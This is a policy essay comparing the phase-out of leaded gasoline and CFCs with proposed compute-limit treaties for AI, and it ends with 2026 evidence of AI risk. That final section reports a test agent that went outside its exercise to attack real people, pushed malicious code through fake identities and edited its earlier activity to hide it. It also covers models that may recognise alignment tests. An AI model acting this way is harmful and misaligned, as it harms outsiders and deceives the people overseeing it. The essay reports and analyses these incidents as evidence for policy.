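The danger of leaded gasoline was obvious almost immediately. Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022) report in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* that of the workers who suffered severe lead poisoning at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, four fifths had convulsions and five died. In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the government noticed, according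 to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*.

Companies stopped selling the additive for a while, and the surgeon general appointed a panel to study it. The panel found no good grounds for a ban but recommended long-term research. Moore says in *DuPont's Duplicity* that nobody did the research. He is a former Senate committee lawyer and a fierce critic of DuPont, which controlled General Motors at the time. In *A 'Gift of God'?*, the historians Rosner and Markowitz also trace the dispute to the 1920s and say that scientists and health officials came under pressure to play down the hazard.

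Drivers had an alternative to leaded gasoline, because some refiners used more advanced equipment to make high-octane gasoline without lead. Moore writes that Sun Oil's unleaded Blue Sunoco had a higher octane rating than Ethyl's fuel and cost two or three cents less per gallon. It lost market share after General Motors introduced a high-compression engine that ran only on leaded gasoline, and by the mid-1950s Ethyl gasoline dominated the American market.

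For decades the lead industry also paid for most research on lead and health. It could stop the scientists it funded from publishing, and it blamed poisoned workers for careless habits. Nearly all the relevant studies published before the early 1970s favoured the industry, according to Bridbord and Hanson (2009) in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. Bridbord and Hanson drafted the first federal limits over the industry's opposition, so theirs is an account from one side of the dispute.

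### How the EPA won in the 1970s

Clair Patterson's work had shown how much industry had raised the lead in people's bodies, but the EPA did not base its rule on his work. Bridbord and Hanson recall that Patterson's findings were hard to translate into a limit on lead per gallon. They also feared that a successful court challenge to one famous scientist would bring down the whole rule, so they relied on many smaller studies.

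The first proposal, in February 1972, used an equation linking lead in the air to lead in blood. Scientists pointed out its weaknesses, and the EPA rewrote the proposal around the lead that settles in dirt and dust, which young children swallow. The departments of health, transportation and commerce all opposed it. An oil embargo had drivers queuing for fuel, and some senior officials thought the rule would never pass. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and in October 1973 judges gave the EPA 30 days to decide. The final rule, issued in December, aimed to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65% by 1980.

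Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges set the rule aside in January 1975. The full appeals court restored it in March 1976, accepting that the EPA could protect the public without waiting for proof of harm. Congress adopted much the same standard in 1977, in the amendments that also gave the agency power over CFCs. Industry had warned that up to 50 refineries might close, but Bridbord and Hanson know of only one closure blamed on the lead rules.

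Meanwhile, carmakers had their own reason to want unleaded fuel. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust pollutants, and carmakers chose to make those cuts with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so a separate EPA rule made unleaded gasoline available for new cars. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer profited from the lead additive.

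Some opponents argued that catalytic converters made a health rule unnecessary, since leaded gasoline would disappear as old cars did. The EPA wanted faster results and feared that carmakers might invent a clean engine that could run on leaded fuel. But without converters, a health rule would have faced more united opposition.

### What blood samples showed

The clearest evidence of harm came after the first rule on leaded gasoline. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that Massachusetts schoolchildren with more lead in their baby teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests, although they had no obvious symptoms of poisoning. The lead industry later tried and failed to discredit Needleman.

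A national health survey happened to be measuring lead in Americans' blood from 1976 to 1980, as refiners began putting less lead in gasoline. Average blood lead fell along with the lead in gasoline. It also rose each summer, when people drove more, which is hard to explain by slower changes such as the removal of old paint. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, an EPA analysis by Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), concluded that gasoline had supplied about half the lead in people's blood during the 1970s. Experiments that changed the isotopes in gasoline lead, so that researchers could recognise it in blood, gave similar results.

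Angrand and colleagues reviewed studies from six continents and found that blood lead declined in every country where governments removed lead from gasoline. But in Mumbai, blood lead stayed roughly constant while the lead in each litre of gasoline fell by half, because people used about twice as much gasoline.

### Reagan's deregulators make the rule stricter

In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the limits on lead in gasoline. It was widely expected to relax them, but fourteen months later it tightened them. In *Leading the Charge*, Loeb gives two reasons for the reversal. The public strongly opposed weaker limits, and refiners who had already paid for equipment to make unleaded gasoline did not want to lose business to those who hadn't. Small refineries that could not afford the equipment were allowed to buy lead rights from refineries that needed less lead. According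 to Loeb, this compromise became a model for the sulphur permits of 1990.

The new limit allowed 1.10 grams of lead in each gallon of leaded gasoline. It worked less well than planned because many drivers put leaded fuel in cars designed for unleaded, mainly to save money. A 1983 EPA survey found that about 15.5% of cars designed for unleaded had been run on leaded fuel. These cars emitted lead, and the fuel soon made their catalytic converters useless.

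In March 1985 the EPA ordered a further cut to 0.10 grams by January 1986. Schwartz and colleagues estimated the effects for 1986 as follows.

| Effect of the 1985 rule in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Less illness and death from high blood pressure, in men aged 40 to 59 | 5,897 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance costs | 914 |
| Less medical care and special teaching for children | 600 |
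| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Extra cost of refining | 608 |
| Net benefit | 7,213 |

Most of the estimated benefit came from new research on blood pressure, which the EPA did not rely on because other scientists had not had time to check it. Without the blood pressure benefits, the net benefit was still $1,316 million. The estimate for children was deliberately low and included no value for lasting damage to their intelligence.

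Savings on maintenance and fuel alone came to $1,101 million, nearly twice the cost of refining. These savings had not led drivers to demand unleaded gasoline, perhaps because someone driving 10,000 miles a year saved only about $17 on maintenance, while leaded gasoline was visibly cheaper at every fill-up.

The analysis helped the rule survive under an administration that wanted less regulation. When EPA later reviewed 15 such analyses, it found that the recommendation for stricter lead limits had produced the largest gain in net benefits. But refiners were already divided by 1982, so the 1985 figures cannot explain why the administration first changed its position.

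### Why the last country stopped only in 2021

In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded gasoline. Many did not require catalytic converters, which had given American carmakers a reason to want unleaded fuel. Refineries in these countries often needed upgrades before they could make gasoline with enough octane without lead. There was no treaty on leaded gasoline, so no fund was obliged to pay for the upgrades and no trade rule stopped companies from exporting the lead additive.

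That year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started a voluntary partnership of governments, companies and campaign groups. It helped pay for refinery upgrades, tested children's blood and publicised the results. Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded gasoline by 2006. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Small piston-engine aircraft still use leaded fuel.

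Octel, the main remaining manufacturer, resisted the phase-out. In the 1990s it ran newspaper advertisements in New Zealand headed "Unleaded petrol and cancer", and a minister began to have doubts, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later accused the company, by then renamed Innospec, of paying or promising more than $9.2 million in bribes to officials in Iraq and Indonesia between 2000 and 2007, and of paying to make a 2006 field test of a competitor's additive fail (SEC (2010)). Indonesia had planned to stop using lead in 2000 but had instead bought 28,390 tons since then, worth $277 million, according to a company note quoted in Peeples (2014).

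The company settled the American case without admitting or denying the commission's allegations, but its British subsidiary pleaded guilty to bribery in Indonesia. British courts sent three former executives to prison, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd*. Bribery in two countries can't explain the delay in more than a hundred others. Old refineries and the absence of outside pressure probably mattered more.

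### How well do the five explanations do?

| Explanation | Acid rain in the United States | Leaded gasoline in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap substitutes | Mostly fits: low-sulphur coal was getting cheaper, though Congress expected higher costs | Partly fits: unleaded fuel was affordable in 1973, but also decades earlier |
| Industry interests | Partly fits: western mines gained and eastern mines lost | Partly fits: carmakers and some refiners gained, but makers of the additive lost |
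| Visible harm | Partly fits: fishless lakes drew attention, but action took 22 years | Poor fit: workers died in the 1920s and no lasting rule followed |
| Party politics | Fits the lasting law, but not the deadlock before it | Fits: the limits survived under presidents of both parties |
| Treaty design | Does not apply | Does not apply within the country |

Lead is strong evidence against the view that a cheap substitute is enough to produce lasting policy. The federal government set no limit on lead in gasoline for half a century, even though, if Moore is right about Blue Sunoco, an unleaded alternative was once cheaper than leaded fuel. In 1986 the stricter rule cost about 0.6 cents for each gallon of gasoline Americans used. A substitute helped a great deal in the sulphur case, but Congress acted before it knew how much it would help.

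Makers of the lead additive are the hardest case for the industry explanation. They were few and had much to lose, which on Olson's argument should make them powerful, and unlike DuPont they could not expect to profit from the replacement. They got their way for fifty years. They lost once the government had research they did not control and a law that allowed it to regulate as a precaution, and once carmakers needed unleaded fuel. This suggests that the explanation should include the interests of every industry involved, including the customers and competitors of the hazardous product's makers.

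Visible harm can also be easy to dismiss, as it was with lead. Deaths in a factory looked like a workplace safety problem, and companies could promise better practices. Evidence about the general public came from instrument measurements, and it contributed more to tightening the limits on lead than to introducing them.

Party politics explains little about acid rain before 1990. Byrd and Mitchell belonged to the same party and took opposite sides because they represented different states. Support from both parties probably helped the law last, but that support came after Congress had found a way to compensate some of the losers.

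Neither American rule depended on a treaty, because Congress could order power plants in Ohio to cut their emissions to protect lakes in New York. Under a treaty, upwind countries have to be persuaded to join. Europe's 1985 agreement required members to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels and set no trade penalty for staying out. Britain, whose sulphur blew towards Scandinavia, did not join and accepted binding cuts only in 1988, under European Community law.

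## Is there a point of control for AI comparable to a CFC phase-out?

The Montreal Protocol limited what a few chemical companies could make and sell, and everyone else had to adjust. It did not have to regulate the millions of people who owned refrigerators. The companies' output was a point of control, a narrow, identifiable and measurable input or activity through which governments can limit a whole hazard. In most proposals for limiting advanced AI, the candidate point of control is the computer chips that developers use to train it.

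Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone knows how to make it safe.

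| What made CFCs controllable | Does it hold for advanced AI in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| A few companies made them | Yes: one company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips |
| Each was an identifiable chemical | Partly: AI chips are easy to identify, but dangerous models are not |
| Governments could count output in tonnes | Partly: developers can count the operations used in training, but each operation achieves more every year |
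| Scientists could measure them in the air | Partly: satellites show large data centres but not what the chips inside are doing |
| They had a limited number of uses | No: the same chips and models do a great deal of ordinary work |
| Other products could do the same jobs | Mostly no: greater ability is what developers are trying to sell |

### Few factories, many uses

The Taiwanese company is TSMC, and its suppliers are nearly as concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had less than a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s, so on this test AI looks easier to control than CFCs were.

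However, TSMC's most advanced production lines also make processors for many other products. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor output, but over 90%, by value, of the fast memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. A limit on the memory or the packaging would therefore mostly affect AI, unlike a limit on processors.

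Even a limit that affected only AI chips would be crude, because a chip that can train a dangerous model can also run a translation service. Most proposals therefore try to limit what people do with the chips. To enforce such limits, governments have to know where the chips are and what they are computing.

### Finding the chips

Scientists discovered illegal CFC-11 production by measuring the gas in the atmosphere. An AI training run leaves no such trace, so investigators have to look for the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of data centres in H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like a supermarket's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software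 that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level.

Sales records help investigators trace AI chips, but they don't cover all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but had identified the data centres housing only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They also think a government might succeed in hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, which is about as many chips as Barnett says a leading model needs.

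These estimates rest on public information, and one open study supplies the 10-megawatt figure. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

### How quickly would a fixed cap go out of date?

A fixed cap on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, allows more capable models each year because developers keep finding better training methods and data. A fixed cap on CFC-12 does not weaken in this way, because a tonne of it does as much damage to ozone today as it did in 1987.

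Suppose governments want to prevent an AI ability that takes 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train, and they sign a treaty banning training runs above 10²⁴ to leave a tenfold margin. If the compute needed for that ability falls by two-thirds each year, it will be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two, and it will reach the cap after about 2.1 years. From then on, a developer can build the model the treaty was meant to prevent without breaking the treaty.

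The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study. Anson Ho, who co-wrote it, gave a new best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026, that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At Ho's best guess, the tenfold margin would last only about a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | A fixed cap loosens tenfold in | A fixed cap loosens a hundredfold in |
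|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Ho's range) | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times (2024 study) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50 times (high end of Ho's range) | 7 months | 1.2 years |

Nobody knows the rate well, because companies often keep their training compute secret and the tests used to compare models soon become too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calculated rates directly from individual models and got 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but warned that the method was unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate than Ho's, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study.

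A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large models more than small ones, including the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. In small experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If other improvements work the same way, developers who can't train bigger models will gain less from each new idea. But those experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, far fewer than it takes to train the models that treaties would cover.

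Ho also thinks that better data explains much of the progress, and a cap on training would not stop data from improving. For example, companies could still use the large models they already have to help train small ones. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute.

### What a cap on training leaves out

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them. The largest public models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody can recall the copies, and Barnett adds that even a government that had deleted every copy of a secret model could not prove to a rival that it had done so. Nobody could recall the CFCs already in the air either, but CFCs slowly break down and do not multiply.

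A limit on training compute doesn't cover improvements made after training. Many current models, for example, give better answers if they run for longer on each question. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Barnett thinks that a dangerous amount of extra running time might still require large data centres, which inspectors would already be watching. But if a model were dangerous in ordinary use, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips. Barnett concludes that preventing such a model from being trained is far easier than containing it.

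The lack of a substitute is harder to overcome. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which chemical kept it cold. AI developers want more capable models, and that same capability could make a model dangerous. A treaty could let everyone keep today's models and develop specialised ones, such as software for self-driving cars, which would satisfy many customers. It would not satisfy a company or an army that wanted a more capable general model than its rival's.

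### What the treaty proposals would limit

The strictest detailed proposal also comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Companies have already trained models above the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

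Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations, but only a week to reach 10²², the level that requires approval. This limit therefore protects well against secret runs at the banned level, as long as that level is still the dangerous one. Ho's best guess is that two years of progress would let a developer do with 10²² operations what now takes 10²⁴.

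For that reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more efficient training. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, few enough for governments to interview. Inspectors would have continuous access to data centres, and intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips. The United States and China would lead the governing council. Countries outside the agreement could not obtain AI chips, a rule similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. Members would respond to violations with sanctions, and could even disrupt a project themselves.

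*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ceiling ten times higher, at 10²⁵ operations, and would build much of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could stop at a set number of operations, or stop working unless an authority renewed its licence. An international registry would record where each chip went, and governments would control exports and production. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough, such as meters on chips and mathematical proof of what a chip has computed. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with human inspectors, but governments may find inspectors harder to accept.

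*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder treaty that would not ban any level of training outright. Developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management, and a network of government safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Because the threshold would only select which models to examine, setting it somewhat wrong would matter less. The main difficulty would instead be the audits, since tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't establish that a model is safe. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot serve as a safety certificate.

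### How a country could leave

According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), proposals have paid much more attention to the limits than to how those limits would end. Finke recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely raise the limit on compute. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

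A member could also leave early, with four months' notice, if it cited extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest anyone has built a leading AI data centre is about four months, so members would have time to respond. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both require three months' notice.

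Making an AI treaty easy to leave might persuade hesitant governments to sign, but it would also make the treaty fragile. A country that left could begin a banned training run at once, because it would still have its chips, whereas if a country left the Montreal Protocol and restarted its CFC factories, the extra damage to the ozone layer would build up over years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and considered the argument for dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep them so that people could go on using existing AI. Their proposed agreement would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades, and one suggested condition for lifting it is several years of success in making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

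Finke also argues that governments can't regulate AI in the same order that they dealt with ozone loss. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to research and left binding cuts for later, which was acceptable because ozone loss was slow. AI develops much faster, so Finke would impose limits first and settle the conditions for relaxing them later.

### Is the 1963 test ban a closer model?

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty began with three countries and needed no inspectors, because each could detect the banned nuclear tests from abroad. A few governments could in principle agree to a similar ban on the largest AI training runs, since only a few countries have the chips for them.

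Detecting a training run is harder, though. A satellite image can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. To find out, inspectors need access to the site or to monitoring devices they trust. In this respect, a training run is more like the underground tests that the treaty left out.

The test ban also worked because moving the explosions underground kept most of the fallout away from people. The harm people fear from AI comes instead from what a trained model can do. If a ban on large training runs led developers to reach the same ability through smaller runs and better methods, the ban would only delay the danger.

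Controls on nuclear materials may be a better comparison than the test ban. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them compare chips to uranium because both are physical ingredients that governments can track. The comparison has limits, because chips give off no radiation and a model can be copied, unlike a bomb. But one arms control study that Hatz describes concluded that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as with a nuclear one, if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods early.

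In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks an international system like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Training the largest models still takes enormous resources and chips that governments could monitor, but running a published model does not.

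Nuclear history also shows that a country that is behind may reject controls it considers unfair. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. Finke estimates that China's best AI models are about seven months behind those of the United States. Chinese officials could also see a freeze as a way to preserve the American lead, whereas Scher and colleagues expect the United States to lose its lead under a freeze.

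### Would compute limits do more good than harm?

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips and supervise known data centres even if the threshold for danger fell far. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Their analysis covers only what is technically possible, and it assumes the United States and China would find a way to check on each other.

Some critics doubt that compute is the right thing to measure. Scholefield and colleagues cite the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who points out that the link between compute and ability is an observed pattern rather than a law of nature. A cap could therefore stop harmless models and miss dangerous ones. This objection is stronger against a ban than against a threshold that only triggers an audit.

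Others worry about what enforcement would do to society. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to monitor researchers and to gather AI chips in a few places, and that their agreement would give up valuable uses of more capable AI. They reply that superintelligence could give far more power to whoever controlled it, perhaps fewer than ten people. This reply depends on superintelligence being fairly close. If it is many decades away, people would accept the treaty's risks and losses now for protection they did not yet need.

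As a compromise, Barnett suggests that governments not ready to impose limits take less demanding steps now to keep that option open. Efficient training methods and published models are almost impossible to take back, and chips that have spread to unknown owners are difficult to find again. Ozone negotiators could start with a 50% cut and tighten it later because each year of research on substitutes made CFCs easier to give up. But AI research reduces the number of chips a dangerous model would need each year, so governments that start with a loose limit may find it harder to enforce a strict one later.

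## How does today's evidence of AI risk compare with the evidence in these cases?

Governments are unlikely to accept costly limits on AI chips without strong evidence of danger. That evidence grew quickly in 2026, when AI agents attacked real computer systems during tests and researchers then reproduced the behaviour in simulations. But nobody has observed the disaster that many researchers fear most, in which people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. The case for limits therefore rests partly on measurements and partly on predictions, as the case against CFCs did in 1987.

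### An incident during a test

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had given seven models a hacking challenge on simulated computer networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, an AI agent had gone outside the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions. Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and a model from OpenAI took the other two.

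In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's choices had made this behaviour easier. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable by permitted means, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. The incident proves that a current model can act this way, but it doesn't show how often one would in ordinary use. The strontium in children's teeth was similarly limited evidence, because it proved that fallout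 had reached people without showing that it had made them ill.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, found in the company's own records, in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August because its first search had missed some transcripts. NASA had likewise held satellite readings of the ozone hole for months before its team noticed them. Anthropic's wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the AI incidents was a lack of monitoring.

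### Repeating the incident in simulation

AISI then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access. They paused the replay just before the agent submitted its code, then edited the summary it relied on to remember its earlier work. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately, it usually answered that this would harm a real person. After the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

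This experiment went some way toward testing rival explanations for the July incident, as the 1987 flights had done for the ozone hole. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real, supplying that evidence should have stopped it. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, but they lack the details of its training that could confirm this.

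They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how widespread the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Two other models did so in 7 or 8% of runs, and the remaining four did so in 1% or fewer.

Anthropic's newest models were among those that rarely attacked, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, meaning whether they act as intended and respect limits. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become safer or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra raised a different problem, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the statement that its tools were returning fabricated results. Nuclear winter researchers also rely on partial tests, such as measuring smoke from forest fires, but measuring the smoke does not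 change how it behaves.

### Measuring what models can do

In the autumn, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing some of the research.

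Figures on AI models' abilities resemble those on the growth in CFC production that worried negotiators in 1986. Both measure a possible cause of harm rather than the harm itself. But chemists could estimate how much ozone a given quantity of CFCs would destroy, and nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance of a catastrophe from a model's abilities.

Outsiders also can't check much of the work, because the best data on AI belong to the companies that make it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. By contrast, anyone could measure CFCs in the air, and two teams on different continents could compare results.

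### Estimating a catastrophe nobody has seen

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The argument is a chain of judgements, including that the models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden abilities and that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely".

Words like "unlikely" can cover a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures and experts call each one unlikely, by which they might mean anything from 5% to 20%. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three lies between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 125, a 64-fold range. The chance could be higher still if one cause produced all three, as when a model that hides its abilities also evades the people monitoring it. Estimates of soot in a nuclear winter have the same weakness, because small disagreements at each step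 multiply.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR affirmed that the risk was low but questioned the report's methods. Reviewers who see only a company's own argument can find gaps in it but can't check the facts behind it.

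Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk from the mid-July models to be low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning about AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but requested no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. This arrangement is better than the one under which the lead industry stopped its scientists from publishing, but it still depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

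Forecasts of what comes next are even less certain. Mowshowitz, a writer who expects AI to be extremely dangerous, extends METR's trend to suggest that AI could be improving itself without human help within a year. Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that some researchers and industry leaders now consider loss of control urgent enough to justify slowing development. But Cotra warns that there is no settled method for measuring whether powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to pass the tests.

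| Kind of evidence | Example from 2026 | Closest earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real incident | Mythos 5 targets a software maintainer | Strontium in baby teeth: measured exposure without proven illness |
| Staged test | 100 simulated hacking challenges | Smoke from forest fires: a partial test of a larger event |
| Capability measurement | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before | Growth in CFC production: a measured cause |
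| Expert judgement or forecast | Anthropic's argument that catastrophe is unlikely, and METR's review | Models of nuclear winter: an event never seen |

### Companies that warn about their own product

Oil companies paid for campaigns that cast doubt on climate science, whereas several leaders of AI companies publicly say their product could be catastrophic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down. Yet ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year.

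Mowshowitz recounts an argument between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin listed Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing, its abandoned promise to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough, and a letter to Congress in which it blamed hacking incidents on faulty test settings. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. Amodei responded with sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. He also argues more broadly that a company can raise industry standards only if its own models are among the best.

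DuPont also wanted rules that would bind its rivals, but CFCs were a small part of its business and it expected to sell the replacements. In this respect Anthropic is closer to an oil company, because AI is its main business and a limit on capable models would restrict what it most wants to sell. It also needs future sales to pay for $500 billion of computing. DuPont's new factories for the replacements gave it a reason to defend the phase-out of CFCs in 1995, but companies that own AI data centres have a reason to keep developing AI.

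A company can favour regulation and still lobby to weaken parts of it. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz considers it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, an earlier federal proposal. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Calvin objected that it would make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

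### Is public opinion splitting by party?

Americans of both parties are worried about AI. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In the same poll, eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

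Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025, to 66%. The gap between the parties was much smaller than on climate change. *Trump and AI*, an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in September 2026, found an even smaller party gap on whether safety should come before innovation.

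| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Put safety before innovation in AI (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Approve of President Trump's AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 40% | 36 |
| Want more federal action on climate (Pew) | 87% | 31% | 56 |

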